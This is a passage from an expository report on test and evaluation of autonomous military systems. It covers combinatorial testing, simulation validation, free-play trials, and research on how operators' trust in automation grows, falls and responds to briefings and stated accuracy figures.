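Suppose the aid fails in 1 per cent of trials over open ground at noon, 3 per cent over open ground at dusk, 4 per cent over forest at noon and 20 per cent over forest at dusk. Dusk alone adds 2 percentage points and forest alone adds 3, so if the two effects added together, the failure rate over forest at dusk would be 6 per cent. The other 14 points come from the interaction between them. A team that tested forest only at noon and dusk only over open ground would have missed this interaction.

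With ten factors, testers cannot run every combination, so they usually run a selected fraction and assume that the more complicated interactions are small. Sparrow and colleagues argue that autonomous systems respond too irregularly for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. The Department of Defense still recommends such experiments, with each round of results guiding the next. Designed experiments efficiently measure the effects of the factors that testers vary, but they guarantee nothing about the combinations left out.

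Combinatorial testing addresses the narrower question of whether any combination of a few conditions causes a failure. Software testers had long checked pairs of values, but nobody had studied how often failures depend on more than two until Richard Kuhn and others at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the failures, and almost none involved more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that, for one web server, a single value caused about 40 per cent of failures, two values together caused another 30 per cent, and three or fewer caused almost 90 per cent.

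Testers can cover every combination of values for small groups of factors, such as pairs, instead of every combination of all the factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs. If each factor has three levels, each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, for a total of 405. Each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs of values. At least nine tests are therefore necessary, but some pairs of values inevitably repeat across tests, so a good plan needs roughly 15. Such a plan is called a covering array, and its size grows slowly with the number of factors. Twenty factors at three levels have about 3.5 billion combinations, but covering their pairs takes only a few more tests than covering the pairs of ten.

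Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) compared pairwise testing with manual test selection in ten software projects. Pairwise tests found 2.4 times as many defects per hour, and 13 per cent more defects in total. Conventional planning can leave large gaps in coverage. NIST's *Coverage Examples* lists a set of train-control tests that covered 83 per cent of pairs but only 55 per cent of three-way combinations. But the tests for one aircraft system covered all pairs and all three-way combinations, even though they were designed without a covering array tool.

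Pairwise coverage still misses failures that need three conditions at once, such as wet shale in low sun. Ten factors at three levels have 3,240 three-way combinations, and each test covers 120. Fifteen tests can cover at most 1,800, so at least 44 per cent never appear. Covering them all takes many more tests. For five factors at three levels, SigmaZone's *Covering Arrays*, a software vendor's help page, gives 37 tests for three-way coverage and 11 for pairs. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), testers typically use covering arrays to supplement other techniques, such as random testing, because a fault may depend on more factors than the array was built to cover.

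Testing a combination of conditions once also does not show how often the system fails under it. If the aid fails in 10 per cent of trials with a certain pair of conditions, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single test of that pair. Repeating each of the 15 tests 30 times would take 450 trials. Lanus and Freeman note that early coverage measures recorded only whether a combination was present, although the number of examples also affects what a model learns.

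The choice of levels creates another gap. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers have to divide a continuous factor into a limited set of values. Tests at "scattered trees" and "closed forest" can miss a failure that occurs only at 45 per cent tree cover. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, identifies timing as another problem. For example, the aid might fail only when a vehicle enters shadow just as the drone turns.

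It is also uncertain whether learned systems follow the pattern that NIST found in ordinary software. Lanus and Freeman observe that if a single feature can predict the answer, the task generally does not need AI. Failures of learned systems may therefore depend on more conditions at once than failures of ordinary programs. However, coverage does seem related to performance. In an experiment with modified images of handwritten digits, performance was higher on images whose combinations of features had all appeared in the training data.

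Testers can use the same idea to find gaps before they fly. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues defined a measure for comparing two data sets by the combinations they contain. For the aid, testers could list the pairs of conditions expected on forest missions, remove those already present in the training and test images, and concentrate on the rest. The Department of Defense's manual cites this kind of comparison between test data and the operational environment as one way to judge whether testing is adequate.

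### What simulation adds to volume and variety

Simulation is the practical way to test autonomous systems in many rare and dangerous conditions. A simulator can produce snow in any season and run faster than real time, and a simulated vehicle can leave the road without hurting anyone. According to the Department of Defense, fast simulation can examine a system's behaviour over trillions of scenarios. But methods that examine so many cases depend on simplifying assumptions, while the most realistic field tests are too slow and expensive to examine more than a few.

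Programmes therefore use several kinds of simulation, adding real equipment as they go. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the testing of a neural network that turns a small satellite to point its sensor at a target while keeping the Sun out of view. The team first ran thousands of tests with a simple physics model. It then ran ten with the software on the flight processor, connected to a more detailed simulation, and eight that also included the attitude-control hardware, before testing the system in orbit. The ten processor tests revealed two problems that had remained after the thousands of simpler tests. The calculation of the pointing commands contained an error, and the commands came too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres.

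To validate a simulator, testers compare it with live results under matching conditions. After the flight, Hobbs and colleagues reran their simulations from the satellite's actual starting position. The simulated and real attitudes usually agreed to within 5 degrees, and differed most while the satellite settled after big turns. They concluded that ground testing can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. The results are good evidence of that for this satellite and task, but the tests did not involve recognising anything in images. A simulator for the threat-recognition aid would have to reproduce leaves, shadows and camouflage, which are much harder to model than a satellite's rotation.

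The department advises testers to compare the spread of live and simulated results as well as their averages. Testers also need enough live trials for the comparison to be informative. If the simulator predicts that the aid will fail in 2 per cent of forest trials, the chance of three or more failures in 30 live trials is about 2 per cent, so seeing that many would give testers good reason to doubt the simulator. With only ten live trials, an aid that really fails 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of passing them all, which would make the simulator appear to be right. When live and simulated results disagree, the department tells testers to find and repair the fault in the model, then repeat the affected runs.

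Thousands of simulated trials can be worth little if they all share a modelling error. Suppose the simulator draws leaves too thinly, so vehicles are easier to see through the canopy than in a real forest. Ten thousand trials might give a failure rate of 1 per cent, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Running a million trials would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 1 per cent.

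All runs on one simulator share its faults, just as encounters on one sortie share the weather, so the correction for trials on the same sortie gives a rough idea of the loss. If those faults produce a correlation of only 0.01, then 10,000 runs are worth about 99 independent trials, and no number of runs can be worth more than 100. To measure this correlation, testers need to compare the simulator's results with those from live trials or a separately built simulator.

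The problem is worse if developers trained the aid in the same simulator, because the aid will have learned to find vehicles under the same thin leaves. The Department of Defense requires test data that share no examples with the training data and that developers have not seen. But test images can meet both conditions and still come from the same faulty model of a forest as the training images. The department's guidebook recommends that testers use government-owned simulators to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. This helps only if those simulators do not reuse the developer's models of terrain and sensors.

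Simulated failures are often more useful than simulated successes. If the aid fails in the simulator under half-open canopy, the testers can check the result with a few dozen trials in a real wood. They can count a simulated success as evidence only after showing that the simulator represents such woods correctly.

### Trials without a script

Designed trials and simulations mostly cover conditions that someone thought to include. In free-play testing, testers set the objective and safety limits, then let the operators and an opposing side decide what to do. The opposing side might drape wet netting over a vehicle or park a tractor beside it to confuse the aid. The operators might fly lower than planned, or use the aid to search for people on foot, which its designers never intended.

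Operational tests in wargames and training exercises offer the best opportunity to observe how a system behaves in use, because it works there alongside ordinary operators and other equipment. The Department of Defense warns that testing components together is necessary but cannot reveal all the behaviour that emerges in complex real surroundings. For instance, a detection aid might mark so many tractors that the operator starts to ignore its alerts, which a test of detection alone would miss.

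Free-play exercises are a poor way to estimate failure rates because nobody controls the mix of conditions, and 50 encounters in one exercise share the same ground, weather and opponents. If an exercise produces no surprises, the aid may be sound, or the opposing crew may have had too little time to find its weaknesses. Safety rules may also forbid the tactics a real enemy would try first.

Its main value is finding conditions to include in the next round of planned tests. If wet netting defeats the aid, testers can add netting to their list of factors and run controlled trials to find out how often it does so, and on which vehicles. To do that, they need the video, the aid's output, the software version and a record of what both sides did, because no test plan describes the event they are trying to reproduce.

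## How operators' trust grows and falls with experience of a system

Testers can choose trials that cover the conditions they care about, but operators learn only from the missions they happen to get. A crew may spend months on easy roads before it meets a hard one. Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that experience makes trust more accurate when operators soon find out whether the system was right. Without that feedback, people may rely on a poor system as readily as on a good one. Seeing a system fail makes operators check it more carefully, but often only the function that failed.

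### Trust after each success and failure

In 1992, Lee and Moray published an early experiment on how trust changes from trial to trial. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes it, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to the automation. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked. In two trials a pump failed to respond accurately, and trust dropped sharply each time. Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of the trust before it, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred.

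Yang and colleagues studied how people react when failures are common, which a study with only two faults cannot show. They gave 75 adults a memory test and an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong. They studied a set of pictures, then tried to pick out the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. After their first choice in each pair, the aid recommended one of the two pictures and they made a final choice. The screen then showed whether that choice was correct, and they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

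It took about three correct recommendations to make up for the trust lost to a wrong one. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant used it to correct a mistake and by 1.2 when he had already been right. A wrong one lowered trust by 5.0 points if it talked him out of a correct answer, but by only 3.7 if he ignored it. An operator may therefore partly forgive a harmless error that a tester would count in full.

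By the last trial, trust averaged 57 in the 70 per cent group, 74 in the 80 per cent group and 82 in the 90 per cent group. The groups had begun with similar attitudes to automation, so forty trials with feedback were enough for people, on average, to trust a better aid more than a worse one. Individuals differed widely, especially in the 70 per cent group, where the standard deviation was 26 points. The ratings are not estimates of reliability, so the average of 57 does not show that the 70 per cent group undertrusted the aid by 13 points.

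Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model with these features. It keeps two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. Each success adds an amount s to α, each failure adds an amount f to β, and the predicted level of trust is:

trust = α / (α + β)

As the totals grow, each new result changes the ratio less, so trust settles. For a system that succeeds with probability r, it settles at:

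rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

If successes and failures count equally, trust settles at r, the system's reliability. Guo and Yang found that failures affect most people's trust more than successes do. If a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success, trust settles at about 0.78 for a system with 90 per cent reliability and about 0.48 for one with 70 per cent. On this model, such a person would trust the system too little even after unlimited experience, provided that trust scores can be compared directly with success rates.

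Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and checked their images for threats over 100 trials. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The participants fell into three groups, which Guo and Yang called Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. A test team that reports only its operators' average trust would miss these differences.

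In the model, long experience also makes trust slow to change. Suppose the crew of the automated vehicle starts with both totals at 5, and that each success adds 1 and each failure 2.5. After 100 lowland routes with two failures, the crew's trust is 0.91. Ten mountain routes with three failures lower it only to 0.86, although the vehicle completes 70 per cent of such routes. If the crew had instead run only ten lowland routes, all successful, the same mountain routes would lower its trust from 0.75 to 0.64, which is closer to the vehicle's success rate there. Real crews may trust the vehicle differently on the two terrains, which a model with a single trust score cannot represent.

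Some experimental evidence suggests that trust responds slowly when a system changes. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which the automation's reliability changed over time and participants received immediate feedback on their performance. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not adjust to the later changes. Testers therefore can't assume that operators will adjust their trust when a software update makes a system better or worse.

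### Whether operators find out that the system was wrong

In the picture experiment, participants learned the correct answer within seconds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without such feedback. The assistants were large language models, the kind of machine-learning system behind ChatGPT. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each before answering again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much this record affected participants' reliance on the assistant.

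When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. When they did not see the answers, they did not learn in four conversations to discount an assistant that was always wrong. They followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that was always right, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of assistant were equally persuasive.

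A good record also did little to increase reliance. Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. In one of the experiments, people followed language models 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. People in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of the questions right, with two answers to choose from, so participants had little knowledge to help them catch a false argument. A trained operator might do better with familiar problems, but is in much the same position as these participants when using a system because it can detect things that the operator cannot.

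With immediate feedback, people can learn to correct for a system that misstates its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants had to say whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so they could succeed only by learning what the reported confidence meant. When the AI was overconfident, they accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19 per cent in the last ten. Their share of correct judgements rose from 55 to 87 per cent.

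Learning was harder when the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence than when it reported high confidence. In that group, 44 per cent of participants had not learned the pattern by the end of the 50 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups.

The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so participants had plenty of errors to learn from. If a system errs once in 100 trials, about 60 per cent of people would see no error in 50 trials. Operators therefore learn about a reliable system's failures much more slowly, even with perfect feedback.

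In the field, feedback is often incomplete as well as slow. If the threat-recognition aid marks a tractor as a military vehicle, the drone's operator can zoom in and see the mistake. If it misses a vehicle under the trees, the video looks the same to him as it would over an empty wood. The aid misses about one vehicle in ten over forest. Suppose it rarely marks anything by mistake. After months of flying, the operator will rightly trust its marks, but he may also come to assume that there are no vehicles where it marks none, which he has had no chance to check. Testers know where they put the vehicles, so they can show operators the misses after each sortie.

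### Constant reliability and failures in training

Feedback from the system helps only if the operator is paying attention to it. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published experiments in which volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel in a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers noticed about four in five of the faults the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only about one in three when it was constant. When they had no other task, they detected the faults well in both cases.

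The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that automation complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it. A test in which the operator has only one screen to watch may therefore miss complacency that would appear on a busy mission.

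*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* mentions an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. Since commanders would not accept a less reliable system just to keep operators alert, a more practical approach is to let operators see failures in training.

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin studied this approach with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurs, the system's automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can open the system's readings to check whether the aid is right. Overlooking a fault because the aid raised no alarm is an omission error, and following a wrong recommendation is a commission error.

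Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students on a system with a diagnostic aid. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and made no mistakes for the others. All the students then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that handled nine faults correctly but raised no alarm for the tenth.

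Eighty per cent of the students who had only been warned overlooked the tenth fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms. The latter had also opened the readings more often while the aid reported no fault, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22 and 18 per cent of the two groups overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned from a single missed alarm what the other had learned in training. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the initial difference is too large to put down to chance.

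For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. 74 per cent of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Training with missed alarms had made students less complacent about the alarm but had not reduced their automation bias towards the diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid gave false diagnoses. Trainees who had seen these failures checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. More checking did not eliminate errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in an experiment on failure training that Bahner,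 Hüper and Manzey published in 2008.

In 1996, however, Muir and Moray had found that distrust of one function of a system spread to others. The Berlin results suggest that trainers should demonstrate failures of every main function, because seeing one fail may not make operators more careful with the rest. For the threat-recognition aid, that would mean showing missed vehicles, tractors marked as threats and vehicles identified as the wrong type. Distrust that stays with the failed function also has an advantage, because operators can keep using the others that work well.

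### The first failure after a long run

The longer a system works without failing, the less likely its operators can become to notice when it does fail. Each success raises their trust, so they check the system less. While it keeps working, checking less has no bad consequences and leaves more time for other tasks, so they cut back further.

An operator may also overestimate how much evidence he has. If he accepts 300 of the aid's results but checks only 30, he has evidence from 30 trials. The other 270 feel like successes because he saw nothing go wrong. Even if all 30 checked results were correct, an error rate of nearly 10 per cent would remain plausible.

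Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested whether long runs of success have this effect. They gave 88 engineering students the spacecraft simulation and told them to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was false. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before another false one at the end.

At the end, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. In this study, unlike the one with missed alarms, the earlier failure was the same kind as the final one, and it did reduce commission errors. According to the 2010 review, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That seems right if "prevent" means eliminate entirely, but one false diagnosis at the start of the session considerably reduced the errors.

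The researchers compared trust ratings for the two groups with the longer run. In the group that saw no failure until later, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell slightly below its starting level after the failure. In the group with the early failure, trust dropped at once, recovered slowly and never reached the other group's level.

But the length of the failure-free run made no significant difference. Six of 44 students followed the final false diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20. Trust grew with success, as the trap would predict, but checking did not decline over the session. Students who had seen no failure opened 92 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 97 per cent for those who had, and both figures stayed roughly steady.

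This doesn't rule out the trap over longer periods. The students used the aid for two hours at most, soon after the researchers had told them to check it, whereas a crew may use a system for months without being reminded. According to the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and overtrust the system. No laboratory can keep participants long enough to reproduce that experience. The experiment does suggest that whether people have seen the aid fail matters more than whether it succeeded five or 20 times in a row.

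Some operators also check without taking in what they see. In the first of the experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, 56 students used the same simulation, about three-quarters of them with an aid. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven had skipped some of the necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right.

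In the 2010 experiment, Manzey and colleagues also asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five seemed to have little or no awareness of what the readings showed. The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to notice it. Testers who record only which screens an operator opened could therefore count a check that had no effect on the operator's decision.

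### People who followed a robot after seeing it err

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, found that people followed a robot in an emergency even after seeing it perform poorly. The experiments described so far suggest instead that a visible failure makes people more cautious. In the 2016 study, a robot guided each of 26 participants to a room, and for half of them it did so badly. When the researchers staged a fire emergency with smoke and an alarm a few minutes later, all 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

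The experiment measured reliance rather than trust, and the participants may have relied on the robot without trusting it much. They had to decide quickly, and some may have thought that a robot in a smoke-filled corridor was there for emergencies, even if it was a poor guide. Others may have assumed the researchers would not let them come to harm.

Operators who see a system fail in a calm trial may report less trust in it and check it more carefully for the rest of the session, but they might still follow its advice in an emergency. To find out, testers need trials in which the operators are under time pressure and the advice is wrong.

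### From low-risk tasks to high-risk ones

The National Academies' report on Air Force testing, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), predicts that continued high performance on tasks with lower risks and consequences will generally give users more confidence in a system when the risks and consequences are higher. The report cites no experiment for this, but the prediction is plausible because crews usually start with easy work, and a good record there is often the only first-hand evidence they have.

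The evacuation study does not fit the prediction well. Following the robot to the room was a low-risk task, and following it during the fire was a high-risk one, as far as the participants knew. Everyone relied on the robot in the second task, whether or not it had performed well in the first.

Professional test crews behaved differently in a study of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers used cockpit videos and flight data to estimate how much they had trusted the system at each stage and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

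During cruise, the system held its flight path more precisely than the pilots could, and their trust in it slowly grew. They needed to trust it more during take-off, and most during landing, when an error would be harder to correct. Although the system had performed well in cruise, the pilot still kept a hand over the disengage switch during take-off and landing to guard against a failure.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The participants rated their trust afterwards, partly from how they had behaved in the videos, so the ratings do not independently explain that behaviour. Most of the study's authors worked for Ribbit, the company that developed the system. Test pilots also expect new equipment to fail, whereas an ordinary crew may not expect failure after several trouble-free months.

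Whether confidence gained on low-risk tasks is justified for a riskier one depends on why the new task is riskier. Sometimes the only difference is that a failure would do more harm. Suppose the automated vehicle has delivered food on 300 dry lowland routes without a failure, and the commander now wants it to carry wounded soldiers on the same roads in the same conditions. It should perform as well as before, because the driving is the same.

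The commander can accept a higher failure rate when the vehicle carries food than when it carries wounded soldiers. A record of 300 clean routes supports a rate of at most about one failure in 100, which may be enough for food but not for the wounded. The crew has good reason to expect the vehicle to drive as well as before, but not to conclude that this is good enough for the new task.

In other cases the task is harder, as on the mountain pass, and the lowland record is barely relevant. Higher stakes and harder conditions also tend to occur together. An urgent medical run is more likely to take place at night, at speed or under fire, so a crew that treats it as the same drive with a different cargo may underestimate both the stakes and the difficulty.

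A programme can make the transfer of trust more reasonable by first testing the vehicle in equally difficult conditions with less at stake. The crew could first take an empty vehicle over the mountain pass at night, with a safety driver ready to take over. A failure would do little harm, but the crew would see how the vehicle handles hairpin bends and loose rock, and might see it fail. The crew's confidence on a later medical run would then come from experience of the same kind of driving.

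## How test reports, briefings and displays affect trust

Most operators never see a formal test. They receive an approval to use the system, a handbook that sets out its operating envelope, a briefing, and what their colleagues tell them. Some also have a live display of the system's confidence level. Each of these gives them only part of the evidence. The testers of the threat-recognition aid know that it found all 270 vehicles over open ground and 27 of the 30 over forest, but its operator may be told only that it found 99 per cent of vehicles, or that it is approved.

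### Trust in the people who ran the tests

Operators who have seen no evidence about a system can still have good reason to trust it if they know that its testers do careful work. According to the National Academies committee, Air Force units that accept new aircraft, hardware or flight software start from trust in the test community. The committee attributes this trust to 70 years of competent work and to a standard sequence of flight tests that crews understand. When a system fails in service, crews expect the testers to find and correct the fault before it returns to use.

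After the approval, crews study the warnings about the system's performance envelope, take classroom instruction, and practise in simulators and in the air. The committee says crews adapt fairly quickly this way, even to terrain-following radar, which guides an aircraft close to the ground.

No pilot could repeat the tests himself, so pilots inherit their trust from the testers. This is reasonable if the testers' methods suit the system. The committee thinks this condition does not yet hold for AI, because existing procedures suit learned software poorly and the test community has not yet established new ones with a comparable record. One speaker told the committee that testers were "not classically trained" for such work. The units that receive the software also lack the staff and equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify it, so the approved version may soon no longer suit the conditions.

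The committee cites no survey of aircrews, so its account of their trust is expert judgement. It worries that crews will be reluctant to trust AI-enabled systems. Crews may also trust them too readily, because an approval for a learned system looks much like an approval for a radar, and crews who have always relied on radar approvals may rely on the new ones just as much. Research offers limited help in deciding whether too little trust or too much is more common. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that most studies of trust in machines concern older automation and that far fewer concern autonomous systems or AI.

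### What people do with a stated accuracy

A briefing can give operators a system's accuracy figure as well as tell them it has been approved. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran three experiments on how much such a figure affects trust. Their participants, ordinary Americans working online, read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person had wanted to see the other again. After each guess, participants saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer.

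The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of earlier cases, and others read no figure. All saw the same predictions. Halfway through, they saw their own score and learned that the model had got 80 per cent of the first 20 dates right.

Before this feedback, participants who had read a stated accuracy of 90 or 95 per cent followed the model more often than those who had read 60 per cent, 70 per cent or no figure. The table gives the share of the variation between participants that the stated accuracy explained.

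| Measure of trust | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How often the final answer agreed with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often participants who disagreed switched to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Participants' own ratings of their trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The stated figure therefore had a small effect, and it mattered less once people had seen results. Paying participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though so small a payment poorly represents the stakes of a military mission.

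In the second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was either 60 or 90 per cent. If the model then got all of the first 20 dates right, people still followed it more when they had read the higher figure. If it got only 55 per cent right, the difference disappeared. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50 and 90 per cent, and with this wider gap the stated figure still had an effect when the model scored 55 per cent. The model's observed score affected trust whatever figure people had read. Participants also seemed to compare the model's score with their own. They followed it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy.

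People do not always interpret a stated accuracy sensibly. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that when people were trying to detect deception, any stated accuracy raised their trust in the machine, even 50 per cent. When the researchers explained the percentage as a frequency, the 50 per cent figure had almost the same effect as no figure. Yin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, followed a model with a stated accuracy of 60 per cent about as often as one with no stated accuracy. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly raise trust. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) observed that nobody had yet shown conclusively whether such information helps people, or which people it helps.

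### The trials behind the figure

Giving the result as a frequency, such as "27 of 30 vehicles", also shows how many trials produced it. That result is compatible with a true rate from 73 to 98 per cent. If the aid had found 2,700 of 3,000 vehicles, the range would be 89 to 91 per cent. People who run test programmes often assume that operators respond to this difference, and so will trust a system more after more trials, or more varied ones.

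Yin and colleagues did not test that assumption. Every participant who saw a figure read that it came from "a large data set". The researchers had used 500 speed daters, but they did not tell participants this number or vary it.

Their feedback screen provides an indirect check. It showed that the model had been right on 16 of the 20 new dates. If those dates were like the earlier 500, participants who had read that the model was 60 per cent accurate should have raised their estimate only to about 61, and those who had read 95 should have lowered theirs only to about 94. The stated accuracy should therefore have mattered almost as much as before. Instead, the differences between the groups' switching rates shrank by roughly half.

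The participants' reaction was partly reasonable, because they did not know how large the data set was. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time also has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20, so they could reasonably suspect that the stated figure did not apply to these dates. But Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in a later experiment with 1,224 people. They used the same task with models that got 11 or 19 of the first 20 dates right, and concluded that people may rely too heavily on the accuracy they have observed, given how few trials it comes from. An operator could similarly give more weight to their first 20 sorties than to a test report based on several hundred.

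Operators may give less weight to the range of conditions tested than to the number of trials. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. The size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy generally influenced people most, and they paid less attention to whether the training data were relevant. The experiment concerned training data rather than test data, and the participants were not choosing a system for their own use. But if operators read test reports in the same way, a report of tests on 3,000 lowland routes would reassure them more about a mountain pass than a report of tests on 30 mountain routes would.

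A programme that depends on this assumption could test it cheaply. It could show officers the same success rate with different numbers of trials and ranges of test conditions, then ask whether they would use the system on a particular mission. Officers who responded to the number of trials but not the range of conditions would need a different briefing from officers who ignored both.

### Colleagues' accounts of a system that rarely acts

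The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It acts so rarely that pilots cannot learn how reliable it is from their own flying. If it saved one aircraft in every 50,000 flying hours, a pilot who flies 200 hours a year would wait 250 years, on average, to be saved. Pilots have to learn from testing, reports of saves, and nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up an aircraft that was in no danger.

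Nuisance activations are evidence of how often the system interferes needlessly, but not of whether it will act when it must. Saves are direct evidence of whether it will act, but there are few of them. Ten saves without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as low as 74 per cent. The count must also include any crash in which the system should have acted but did not, which squadron stories may leave out.

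Testers can stage far more near-collisions than the fleet will have by accident, and they can choose the speeds and angles. Several hundred staged dives are therefore stronger evidence than ten saves, provided that they resemble the real emergencies. Pilots may still find a colleague's survival more convincing. A briefing can use pilots' interest in the saves without letting them replace the test results if it reports both and gives the number of each.

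### Telling operators where a system fails

Operators can learn where to expect trouble from a list of a system's limits, but not from its success rate. In his thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers' trust*, Khastgir treats testing and briefing as two parts of one problem. Testers need scenarios that reveal what an automated car can and cannot do, and drivers then need to learn the results.

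Khastgir's team studied the effect of such a briefing in a driving simulator at the University of Warwick. Participants sat in the front passenger seat of an automated car, holding an emergency stop button. They rode around the campus twice, for about ten minutes each time, and met five hazards on each complete ride. The car could handle only one of the hazards for 21 participants and four for another 12. Before the second ride, a researcher explained what the car could not do and why, for example that a cheap camera works poorly in rain and fog.

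After the briefing, average trust in the weaker car rose from 32 to 65 on a scale of 0 to 100, and trust in the stronger car rose from 54 to 71. The effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.52), meaning the briefing accounted for about half of the change in ratings that was not due to the type of car. Fifteen other people rode in both cars without a briefing, and their trust did not change significantly between the first ride and the second.

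All 21 people in the weaker car had a crash on the first ride, compared with eight on the second. Their needless stops rose from 0.5 per ride to about 2.7. Part of that increase may be because crashes ended the first rides early, which left less time for needless stops. In the stronger car, neither crashes nor needless stops changed significantly.

The briefing made people safer in the weaker car, but their trust ratings look badly calibrated. They trusted a car that failed at four hazards out of five almost as much as one that failed at a single hazard. This may be because the researchers had told participants that trusting the system meant believing that it "does what it says on the box". A car that fails exactly where the briefing said it would arguably meets that description. The crash figures suggest that people had learned when to step in, but a tester who saw only the ratings would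 conclude that the briefing had caused overtrust.

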